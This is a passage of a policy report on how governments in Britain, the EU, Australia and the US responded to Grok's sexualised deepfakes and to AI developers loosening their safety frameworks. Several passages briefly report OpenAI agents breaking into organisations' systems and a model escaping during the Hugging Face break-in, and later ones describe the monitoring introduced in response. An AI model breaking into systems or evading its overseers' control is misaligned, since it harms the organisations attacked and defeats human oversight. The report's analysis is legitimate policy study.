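France acted first. On 2 January its government called the images "clearly illegal" and said they might breach EU law, according to Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026). French authorities also widened an existing investigation into X to cover deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people). Vergnolle links to a March report in Le Monde that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value.

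*Undressed Images Spur Regulators* recounts that India's technology ministry told X to remove unlawful content and punish the users responsible. The ministry also ordered the company to review Grok's technology and governance, fix any shortcomings and report back. A month later, India hosted the summit whose declaration contains neither the word "risk" nor the word "safety". The government was evidently willing to demand safeguards from one company while leaving the subject out of a diplomatic text.

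Indonesia and Malaysia went further, blocking Grok by 12 January. Blocking is crude because it also stops people from using the chatbot to write a letter or check a fact, but it works faster than an investigation. Japan only asked X to deal with the images. The speaker of Poland's parliament used the case to argue for stronger protection of children on social networks.

The United States government did less. Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reported on 19 January that Grok's image tool was still operating there with limited government intervention, although California's attorney general had opened an investigation five days earlier.

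### What xAI changed

X made its first change on 8 January, limiting image-making through Grok's public account to paying users. The same day, the European Commission ordered the company to preserve its documents on Grok. Paying users had made 22% of the images before the change and made virtually all of them afterwards, so AI Forensics took the view that X had turned the restriction into a source of income. Henry Ajder, an expert on deepfakes, told Fortune (2026) that "a month's subscription is not a robust solution".

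On 14 January X said that the account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. Its output had already changed. AI Forensics found people in minimal clothing in about half of the images it sampled at the end of December, but in fewer than 10% by 13 and 14 January. Removing existing images took longer. The Center for Countering Digital Hate had found sexualised images of children in its sample, and 29% of them were still on X on 15 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

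The new limits did not cover Grok's own app and website. Euronews (2026) reports that AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations with Grok on 19 January and found that the overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. Nine Reuters reporters tested the chatbot after X announced the limits. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reports that it still produced sexualised images after they told it that the person did not consent. Grok's public account was no longer producing images on the same scale.

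Later checks found that the problem had eased further but not ended. In April NBC News found dozens of sexualised images of real people that users had posted on X over the previous month, according to NewsX. In June researchers told WIRED that xAI's filters seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people, and users of deepfake forums were complaining about them. But WIRED also found that Grok's website still hosted sexual deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

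Government pressure probably contributed to these changes, since X tightened its rules twice within two weeks of the French government's complaint. Victims, journalists and campaigners were also pressing the company, and the timing can't show whose pressure mattered most.

### The British and European investigations

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, platforms must assess the risk of illegal content spreading on their services, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering it, and remove it quickly. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order internet providers to block a site.

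The Act covers X much better than it covers Grok. Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February that the law applies mainly to search engines, publishers of pornography and services where users share content with each other. Its duties on illegal content generally don't apply when someone makes an illegal image alone in the Grok app, but they do apply once the image is on X. Ofcom therefore could not investigate xAI for generating illegal images in its app, and instead considered whether to investigate the company's age checks for pornography. Also on 3 February, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, began investigating X and xAI, including whether they had adequate safeguards against harmful images made from people's personal data.

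In February and March Ofcom staff tested X and Grok using the regulator's own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert. On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case, setting aside the duties on protecting children from harmful content to concentrate on illegal content, which includes child sexual abuse material. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that the regulator had found that accounts without a verified adult user could still reach pornography in certain conditions, and that X had fixed the problem immediately. Ofcom had not issued a provisional finding, but planned another update before the end of the year.

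The European Commission opened its case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the two main issues are whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and whether it sent the Commission a separate risk assessment before adding Grok. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

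Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok in its risk reports because Grok is either part of the platform or closely related to it. If the Commission disagreed, other platforms could keep a risky feature out of their reports by treating it as a separate product. AI Forensics points out that the EU's law didn't cover Grok's own website and apps, a limit it shares with Britain's law.

The Commission had not decided the Grok case by 3 December, when it published provisional findings against Meta over scam advertisements in an investigation it had opened in April 2024. Compared with that investigation, ten months without a finding on Grok is not unusual, and it is poor evidence that American pressure has made officials hesitate. But it is a long time for a case in which the images were public and the company has already changed its product.

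### The new bans

Britain had already made it a crime to share an intimate image of someone without their consent, including one made with AI. On 6 February 2026 it also became a crime to create such an image or ask for one. This law applies to the person making the request. Ministers also promised to ban the supply of "nudification" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. A ban that covers only tools whose main purpose is undressing people could miss a general-purpose chatbot such as Grok.

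The EU added its ban to the AI Act through the Omnibus, and the ban took effect on 2 December. *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026) describes two prohibitions. One covers systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) explains that the ban also affects general-purpose tools, because a company may not put a system on the European market without adequate technical safeguards against making this material. These safeguards include designing the system to handle such requests safely and detecting abuse.

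| Law | What it covers | Does it cover illegal images made privately in Grok's app? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | Mainly platforms, search engines and pornography services | Generally not, though pornography requires age checks | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue |
| EU Digital Services Act | Online platforms, including X | No | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| New bans in the EU AI Act | AI systems | Yes | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |

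The EU ban denies market access to developers that leave out a particular safeguard. It may still miss much of what Grok published in January, because images of people in bikinis don't show their intimate parts. AI Forensics had warned against narrow definitions, noting that removing a Muslim woman's hijab in an image can also humiliate her.

Enforcement had barely begun by early December. Nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still available in the EU the day after the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The Commission had asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were keeping such apps off their platforms. Vergnolle questions whether the EU needed another law when it had yet to enforce the old one against X. But better enforcement would not have been enough, because the old law did not apply to the Grok app.

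### The charge of censorship

Musk accused the British government in January of wanting an excuse for censorship. American officials have made a similar complaint about the Digital Services Act. In September the US Justice Department applied to support X in a European court case against a €120 million fine. The fine concerned X's blue checkmarks, which the Commission considered deceptive, rather than Grok's images. A senior department official accused the Commission of trying to "control American engines of innovation and economic growth" (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

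Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, replied that the EU has a "sovereign right" to make laws that protect its citizens and that it enforces them objectively. When Ofcom opened its investigation, it made the narrower point that platforms can protect people in Britain without blocking the same content for users elsewhere.

Free expression is a reasonable concern when a government blocks a whole service, and Ofcom says it would rarely ask a court for a block, partly for that reason. Free expression is a much weaker argument for letting users publicly post images of strangers undressed by Grok. X didn't make that argument, and said it had "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity and child sexual exploitation.

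### Why other weak safeguards might not get the same response

The Grok case is good evidence that governments that talked about competitiveness would still act against a developer with weak safeguards. None of the governments described here rewarded xAI for being less strict, and several took measures against it. Any benefit came from the market. X's head of product said on 6 January that the platform had just had its highest engagement ever, though he did not mention the images.

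But Grok's failure was unusually easy to act on. Women could recognise themselves in the images and complain, and anyone with an account could see that the safeguards had failed. Sharing many of the images was already illegal, and regulators had powers over the platform. xAI could also fix much of the problem without making Grok less useful to most customers, so ministers risked little investment by demanding a fix.

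Weak safeguards against catastrophic misuse are harder to see. If a model would help someone make a biological weapon, the conversation is private, and there may be no victim until an attack. Finding the weakness beforehand takes expert testers with access to the model, and Britain still has no legal power to require that access. Fixing it may also delay a valuable product, and a government competing for investment has more reason to resist that delay. Some failures are in between, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of identifiable organisations. Politicians in Britain, Australia and the EU responded forcefully, but only after the break-ins.

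## Contracts, partnerships and investment

Governments buy AI as well as regulate it, so they could reward a developer for lighter safeguards with a contract, a partnership or help with a data centre. Britain signed partnership agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025, and Australia signed one with Anthropic in April 2026. None of the four agreements rewards a developer for weaker safeguards, but they also set almost no minimum standard. The clearest case of a government using a contract to press for weaker safeguards is in the United States, where the Pentagon dropped Anthropic in early 2026 for refusing to lift limits on how the armed forces could use its models. Politicians in Britain and Germany then invited the company to expand in their countries.

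### Britain's agreements with developers

Peter Kyle signed the first agreement in February 2025, the day before he renamed the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) set out the two sides' plan to explore how AI could help people use government services online. Anthropic would also share data on how people use its models and continue its research with the institute.

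OpenAI's agreement followed in July. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), the company and ministers would look for uses of AI across the public sector, including in justice, defence and education. They might also explore a role for OpenAI in AI Growth Zones, where the government promises data centres faster planning approval and help with electricity. The memorandum says only that they "may" share more technical information with the institute.

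Google DeepMind promised the most on safety. In the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (UK government, 2025), signed that December, it offered the UK AI Security Institute "priority technical access" to its frontier models and more information on signs that AI progress is accelerating. On the same day, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) announced a separate research agreement on safety and security.

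| Agreement | What the developer offers | What it may gain | Safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and Anthropic, February 2025 | Help with online services; data on AI use | Work with public services and British researchers | Continued research with the institute |
| Britain and OpenAI, July 2025 | Help for civil servants and small businesses | A possible role in AI Growth Zones | Possibly more information for the institute |
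| Britain and Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Early use of its research tools for British scientists; engineering help | A chance to offer "Gemini for Government" | Priority access to frontier models; joint research |
| Australia and Anthropic, April 2026 | Data on AI use; support for start-ups and training | Talks on energy and infrastructure planning | Technical exchanges with Australia's AI Safety Institute |

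All four agreements are voluntary, and none requires a developer to test its models for dangerous abilities. Google DeepMind's comes closest to requiring a safeguard. In it, the company agrees to try to build a version of Gemini for English schools that meets the government's expectations for safety in education.

Ministers also tried to keep the partnerships separate from purchasing. Google DeepMind's agreement gives the company neither an advantage nor a disadvantage in competitive processes and involves no public money. But a company that has spent months working with a department will know the department's needs, which may help it in a later tender.

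These partnerships include safety testing, but a developer can withhold a model without losing the partnership. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute in September 2026, it did not breach its agreement, because it had never promised access. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reports fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review frontier models.

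Access returned in October, but Narayan was cautious about how long it would last. He said anyone relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026). On 3 December, Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore told MPs that the institute was still testing the most capable models before their release (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026).

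Anthropic had withheld a model from testing without losing its partnership with the British government, and was still describing itself as a partner that week. It would also have kept the partnership if it had handed the model over, so the agreement gave it no reward for avoiding the test and little reason to take it.

### What Australian officials wanted from Anthropic

Australia's agreement with Anthropic gives the company no preferential treatment in procurement, grants or regulatory decisions (Australian Government, 2026). It rules out such treatment more explicitly than the first two British agreements do.

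Officials later released some of their internal papers under freedom of information law. The Australian Government's briefing for ministers, *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026), listed encouraging Anthropic's investment and operations in Australia as the first aim. Ministers were also to stress the importance of managing AI's effects on the economy and society. Officials noted only as background that Anthropic "positions itself as a safety-focused AI developer", and they also recorded that it had no government grants.

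The papers show that in March 2026 officials asked Anthropic to discuss how the agreement could recognise the government's expectations of companies that build data centres and other AI infrastructure. Anthropic agreed to align its Australian operations with those expectations. Officials noted that the company would also extend to Australia a promise it had made in the United States to pay its share of the cost of generating and transmitting electricity.

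Officials also drew up an agenda for a technical meeting on safety, covering Anthropic's safety framework, its testing for misuse, and how to report a crisis affecting public safety. In the final agreement this became "technical exchanges", with no duty to report anything. The agreement is not legally binding, so even its promises on data centres depend on goodwill. Still, Australia had asked for and received a specific commitment on infrastructure, and it could have asked for one on incidents. Two months later, an agent from OpenAI, rather than Anthropic, broke into the Medicare website.

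### Buying AI for public services

British departments already use several developers' models. Officials use OpenAI's GPT-4o in a tool called Consult, which sorts the public's responses to consultations, according to the UK government's *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*. The technology department chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website. The assistant will start by helping people find work and training. Anthropic advertises the project as putting safety first, but a supplier's description of its own product is weak evidence of why officials chose it.

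British and EU procurement law lets public bodies score quality as well as price, so a buyer could give marks for safeguards relevant to the contract. From December 2027, the AI Act's high-risk rules will also set minimum requirements for many of the systems that European public bodies buy. These requirements will exclude the worst products but give no advantage to developers that exceed them.

Buyers probably care more about safeguards that protect their own users than about other safeguards. A department that wants an assistant for jobseekers has an obvious reason to check that it won't insult them or give them bad advice about benefits. It has less reason to ask whether the developer could contain an agent during an internal test, or stop a foreign government from stealing the model, because those failures would mostly harm other people. A tender could therefore unintentionally favour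 a polite and accurate chatbot from a developer that is careless about catastrophic risks.

An outsider would need information beyond a contract announcement to find out whether that has happened, including the scoring criteria and the losing bids. Britain's selection of Anthropic and its use of OpenAI's models therefore show only that it buys from both companies.

### Data centres and computing

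Much larger sums go into computing. The UK government (2025) said a technology agreement with the United States had helped secure more than £24 billion of private investment in British technology in November 2025 alone. In June 2026 ministers launched a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, according to the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*. The investment plan that von der Leyen announced in Paris included €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI models.

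Governments support these projects mainly to attract investment and depend less on foreign companies. A developer can serve both aims equally well whether or not it is careful about safety. Only the terms of individual deals would show whether officials added conditions on safeguards.

Such conditions would be easier to attach to computing time than to buildings. The owner of a data centre may rent it out and develop no models of its own, so it has no safety framework to publish. But a public body could require a developer to publish one before receiving subsidised computing. Suppose the EU subsidised computing for Mistral, which METR lists among the companies without a published framework, and did not require one. Mistral would probably receive the subsidy because it is European, and publishing a framework would not make it less eligible. The EU would therefore not be rewarding lighter safeguards,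 though it would miss an easy opportunity to ask for stronger ones.

The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* with Britain sets out plans to promote exports of chips, data centres and models, and to develop the partnership between the two countries' AI institutes. It describes the institutes' shared mission as promoting "secure AI innovation". Britain's safety testers are therefore part of a deal meant largely to sell more AI. This may protect their budget, but it could make an unwelcome test result more awkward.

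### The Pentagon drops Anthropic

The Pentagon wanted permission to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 4 March 2026 the Pentagon formally notified Anthropic that it considered the company a risk to the military supply chain. Rosen (2026) calls this an unprecedented move against an American company. A judge later temporarily blocked the blacklisting.

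Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) points out that a customer may reasonably refuse a supplier's terms and go elsewhere. The Pentagon did so, signing a new contract with OpenAI. But the designation also restricted how other military suppliers could work with Anthropic, a much heavier penalty than losing one contract.

Anthropic would presumably have kept its contract if it had dropped the two limits, so the American government made weaker limits a condition of doing business with it. It is less clear whether the government rewarded OpenAI for lighter safeguards, because that depends on what limits OpenAI accepted in its contract and whether it would have lost the deal by insisting on Anthropic's.

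London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, wrote to Anthropic's Dario Amodei and accused the American government of trying to punish the company "for refusing to remove ethical safeguards", according to Eastern Eye. He praised the company's steadfastness and invited it to expand in London. City AM's *Sadiq Khan invites Anthropic to move to London* reports that he offered it a "stable, proportionate and pro-innovation environment". Khan openly courted a developer partly because it had kept a safeguard. However, he also promised light regulation in the same letter, and a mayor does not control national AI policy.

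The national government courted Anthropic too. According to City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*, which follows a Financial Times report, officials drew up proposals, with Downing Street's support, that included a larger London office and a London stock exchange listing. Kyle, by then business secretary, told the Financial Times that Anthropic was one of many fast-growing companies he wanted to invest more in Britain. The US defence clash may have interested officials mainly because it made the company easier to attract.

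Anthropic then announced a London office with space for 800 people, four times its British staff. Quinn reports in *Anthropic Announces Major UK Expansion* that Pip White, who runs the company's business in the region, cited Britain's institutions "that understand what's at stake with AI safety" as one reason. White also cited the country's businesses and skilled workers. Companies usually praise the host country in such announcements, but if White meant it, the AI Security Institute was helping Britain attract investment, contrary to the worry that safety drives companies away.

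In Germany, Matthias Mieves, digital policy spokesman of the Social Democrats, the junior coalition party, went further and urged Chancellor Friedrich Merz and von der Leyen to offer Anthropic a base in a large European city, European investors and a guaranteed partnership. He told the broadcaster DW that Anthropic's refusal showed it cared about protecting individuals, which suited European law, but admitted that the plan would probably fail. Daniel Abbou, head of a German AI industry association, pointed out that Anthropic depended on American investors and cloud computing, and suggested a joint laboratory in Europe instead.

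On 12 June, the United States barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models, which gave European governments a different reason to want the company. *Anthropic in the EU?* (McCann, 2026) reports that Austria, concerned about access to the models, asked the European Commission to explore establishing the company in the EU.

British politicians also discussed the June ban mostly in terms of power. In Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026), Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, criticised Britain for putting safety ahead of building its own AI. Narayan called AI capability the "central question" for national security and defence, and worried about whether Britain would have models capable enough to fight a war. In March, by contrast, Khan and Mieves had admired Anthropic for limiting what its models could do in war.

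### Matt Clifford joins Anthropic

According to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns*, Matt Clifford had advised Keir Starmer, Burnham's predecessor, on AI and written the government's AI action plan, which led to a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI. On 2 September 2026 he announced that he was joining Anthropic in a global lobbying role. He intended to remain chair of ARIA.

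Chi Onwurah objected in the House of Commons letter in which she also asked about the Hugging Face break-in. She called Clifford's plan "a clear conflict of interest" and asked how ministers would keep commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. She also asked whether any conflict would be too serious for him to manage by withdrawing from particular decisions. Clifford resigned as chair two days later.

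The science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), replied on 18 September that officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and agreed restrictions in August. These would have required Clifford to withdraw from decisions that could benefit Anthropic and to ensure that ARIA's information did not help the company. The department therefore knew of the conflict a month before the public did and thought it could manage it.

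Clifford was to stay until 6 November while ministers looked for a successor. During that time ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic, and it had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was applying the restrictions. McDonald also ordered a review of how the department handles conflicts of interest. He did not say what kind of conflict would be too serious to manage with such restrictions, and he left Onwurah's questions about AI safety for Narayan to answer.

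Rishi Sunak, who was prime minister when Britain held the Bletchley summit, made this move before Clifford, becoming a paid adviser to Anthropic in 2025. He first had to seek advice from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which examines the jobs former ministers take. In its *Advice Letter* (2025), the committee considered the decisions he had taken in office and the information and influence he might bring to the company.

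These appointments could give Anthropic better access to ministers than its rivals have. But that access would be a reward for lighter safeguards only if officials granted it for that reason, and a well-connected developer can lobby for strict rules as well as loose ones. Anthropic was publicly asking for AI safety legislation in late 2026. The greater danger is that officials who hope to work for a developer may hesitate to annoy it, regardless of its safeguards. Restrictions on Clifford after he took the job could not address this danger.

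### What governments and companies keep private

The public evidence doesn't show Britain or Australia favouring a developer because its safeguards were weaker. Khan's letter is the best evidence of a politician favouring one because its safeguards were stronger. But a published agreement is unlikely to reveal an improper favour, and outsiders know much less about the negotiations behind it.

Australian officials blacked out part of the list of what Anthropic wanted from its meeting with ministers. They also withheld everything under the heading "Sensitivities", using an exemption for information that could damage international relations. That section may have concerned the Pentagon dispute, which was only weeks old. The dispute did not start the talks, because an Australian minister had already discussed the agreement with Amodei in India on 18 February.

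In Britain, MPs on the Business and Trade Committee asked ministers to publish the assessments and advice behind the decision to let Matt Clifford keep both jobs (*Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA*, 2026). McDonald's reply to Onwurah eleven days later described the restrictions but did not include the assessment.

Companies also withhold information from Parliament. In November METR, using Anthropic's internal data, found that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic removed parts of the report before publication and refused the committee's request for the full version. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, argued that the removed material could help other developers progress faster, but accepted that removing it made METR's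 work harder to check.

That is a sensible reason not to publish the material, but a weaker reason to withhold it from MPs who would read it in private. Byrne (2026) made this point the same day in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Britain's agreement with Anthropic contains no duty to share such information with Parliament.

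## Whether developers loosened their own safety frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI both loosened parts of their safety frameworks after the Seoul summit. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew what many people had understood as a promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low. It partly blamed a political climate that favoured competitiveness, but complained specifically only about the American government. By the autumn both companies had added safeguards, and the heads of the leading developers were calling for slower progress.

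A developer might have weakened its framework because it expected governments to reward lighter safeguards, because it wanted to keep up with rivals, or because a promise had become expensive to keep. The dates of the changes and the companies' explanations help distinguish these causes.

### Revisions since Seoul

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's safety framework, includes a log of changes since September 2023. The table lists the main changes since the Seoul summit alongside OpenAI's revision of April 2025.

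| Date and company | Loosened | Tightened | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, Anthropic | Full testing after six months of improvements to a model, instead of three | New threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research | Frequent tests left too little time for thorough ones |
| March 2025, Anthropic | No promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | New threshold for helping states develop weapons | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
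| April 2025, OpenAI | May adjust to less careful rivals; persuasion leaves the framework | Reports on how well safeguards work | Lessons from testing; more frequent model updates |
| May 2025, Anthropic | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Nothing | Theft by insiders adds little to the risks in question |
| February 2026, Anthropic | Implied promise to pause; some future security requirements | Regular risk reports and published safety goals | Competition, politics and inconclusive tests |
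| July 2026, Anthropic | Fewer employees see the full risk reports | Must disclose when it removes material from the public version | Sensitive information in a growing company |

Most of these revisions also tightened something, so listing only the weakened promises would exaggerate how much the companies loosened their frameworks. But from April 2025, the companies mostly added reports and goals, while some of the promises they dropped had limited what they could do.

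Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, the same month it put the standard into effect. It argued that people seeking help with a weapon were more likely to trick a model into giving it than to steal the model. That may be right, but the timing invites the suspicion that Anthropic could not have met the old standard, and neither explanation involves a government.

### OpenAI's clause about competitors

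OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets four conditions on the new clause. Before relaxing its requirements, the company would confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

These conditions are stricter than a right to copy the least careful competitor, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The condition about overall risk also becomes easier to meet as other companies become less careful. If a rival's model already helped novices break into hospital networks, OpenAI could conclude that a slightly safer model with the same abilities would add little danger. A third company could then point to OpenAI's model to justify its own. Standards could fall across the industry while each company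 believed it had added little risk.

OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework, leaving it to rules on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) noted that, in work on the EU AI Act, testing models for their potential to spread disinformation had similarly changed from mandatory to voluntary. This is the closest match between a European retreat and a company's, but it isn't evidence that one caused the other. OpenAI had adopted new criteria for the risks it tracks, including that they be measurable and either sudden or irreversible, and persuasion fits those criteria poorly.

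Pressure to release models quickly explains the revision at least as well. The Decoder covered the revision alongside reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The company itself wanted automated tests that could keep up with more frequent model improvements.

One early critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argued that the framework was not much of a commitment, partly because OpenAI had not worked out how to respond to a model at the "Critical" level. OpenAI had to work out that response sixteen months later.

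### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of causing catastrophe without adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February dropped that wording and separated what Anthropic would do whatever its competitors did from what it thought the whole industry should do.

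Anthropic kept its existing protections against the theft of its models and against their use in making chemical and biological weapons. It had also planned to protect more capable models against thieves working for governments, but it turned that plan into a recommendation for the industry.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, shows that the earlier versions of Anthropic's promise always had an escape clause. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second version let it do so if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections. Anthropic put the clause in a footnote, and many people never realised that the promise was conditional.

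In exchange, the company promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering some models that only its own staff use. It has to admit when it thinks a model poses a significant risk, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous. It also publishes non-binding safety goals, some of which have produced results. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October 2026 the company completed an automated system for finding ways round its biological weapons filters, ahead of a January 2027 target.

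Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's revision at first but came to view it more favourably, because they preferred an honest statement to a promise the company would not keep. They still thought it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also worried that other developers would use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more in return.

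### The reasons Anthropic gave

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. The first was that tests had become inconclusive. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials with volunteers or scientists might settle whether the risk was high, but they took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended.

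Anthropic's second reason was political. It complained of an "anti-regulatory political climate" and wrote that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, while discussions of safety had yet to gain meaningful traction "at the federal level" in Washington. The company therefore cited the shift from safety to competitiveness as one of several causes.

The third reason was that a single company could not meet the strictest requirements. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, an American research institute, that found nobody could yet secure a model against the most capable states. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

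This is a real problem, but the argument also suits any company that wants to keep going. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation had not yet arisen; it was giving up the promise because it expected to need the freedom later. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

### What this did to the Seoul promises

Anthropic announced and explained the change, as the Seoul commitments require. The new policy fits less well with the Seoul promise to hold back a model, "in the extreme", if the company cannot keep severe risks below its thresholds. It allows Anthropic to conclude that AI poses a high risk across the industry and still go ahead, partly on the ground that its own models add relatively little to that risk. Anthropic's board and the trust that helps oversee the company would have to approve.

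That is not a clear breach, because the Seoul text lets each company set its own thresholds. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it chose. But that gives outsiders much less to hold the company to than a promise to pause would.

Some signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu by METR's count, had published no framework to loosen, and governments did not object at the later summits. The EU did more about Mistral, which must give the AI Office a framework under the Code of Practice.

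In August 2025, British lawmakers complained about Google DeepMind's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They were objecting to how the company had carried out its promises, not to a change in its written framework. Ministers signed their partnership with the company four months later. Google DeepMind would probably have got the partnership if the report had been on time too, but the delay does not seem to have harmed its standing with the government much.

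### Washington, rivals or Europe

Anthropic's own account suggests that Europe was not the source of the climate the company described. In the same announcement, it counted as a success that the EU, California and New York had started to require safety frameworks. It did not mention Britain. British ministers' failure to introduce a frontier AI bill may have contributed to that climate, but nothing Anthropic published shows that it did.

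The dates also fit competition as an explanation better than a change of tone in European capitals. Anthropic broadened its escape clause in October 2024, before Trump's re-election and four months before the Paris summit. OpenAI added its clause about competitors two months after the summit, which is consistent with political influence, but the clause concerns rival developers, not governments. Anthropic withdrew its promise six months after the EU's duties for frontier models took effect.

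Those duties also make the frameworks a less complete guide to what a company does. Anthropic uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal obligations, so it could weaken a voluntary promise and still comply with the law. If EU officials enforced the law strictly, a looser voluntary framework might make little difference to models on sale in Europe.

Washington's influence is harder to rule out. Anthropic published its revision eight days before the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. But Anthropic kept its limits on military use, so it was not giving in to the government on everything. A more plausible explanation is that federal inaction left competitors free to move faster, so a company that paused alone would fall further behind.

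New capabilities made that burden more immediate. A promise to stop at a distant threshold does not constrain a company until its models approach it, and Anthropic revised its policy when it could no longer be sure that its models were below some of the thresholds. Neither company cited customer demand as a reason, but companies would rarely admit to that even if slower releases were losing them sales.

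Internal drafts and board papers could show when each company first considered the changes and whose decisions it had in mind. The proposals should follow competitors' releases if rivalry was the main cause, or test results likely to trigger expensive safeguards if model capabilities were. The case for British or EU influence would be stronger if a company had loosened a practice soon after officials there dropped a related demand, but kept it in places that still required it. Proving that a company was rewarded for loosening its framework would take more specific evidence, such as an official's offer of a contract or legal relief that a stricter framework would have ruled out.

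*Silent Revision* traces changes that suggest loosening was common. But Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which also signed in Seoul, may have changed their frameworks for different reasons than Anthropic and OpenAI did.

### Tighter controls after the Hugging Face break-in

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its safety framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the decision to the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that a new model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for hacking. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold.

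OpenAI also began requiring a new kind of monitoring for its most capable training runs. The system checks a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of anything worrying. It adds about 20% to the computing needed. The company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

OpenAI accepted a substantial increase in computing, of a fifth, for monitoring that no law specifically required at the time. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the model's Critical rating. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The framework lacked a worked-out response to such a model, which had become an urgent practical problem.

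Not everything moved towards more caution. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). In November, OpenAI let four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, begin assessments from inside the company (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

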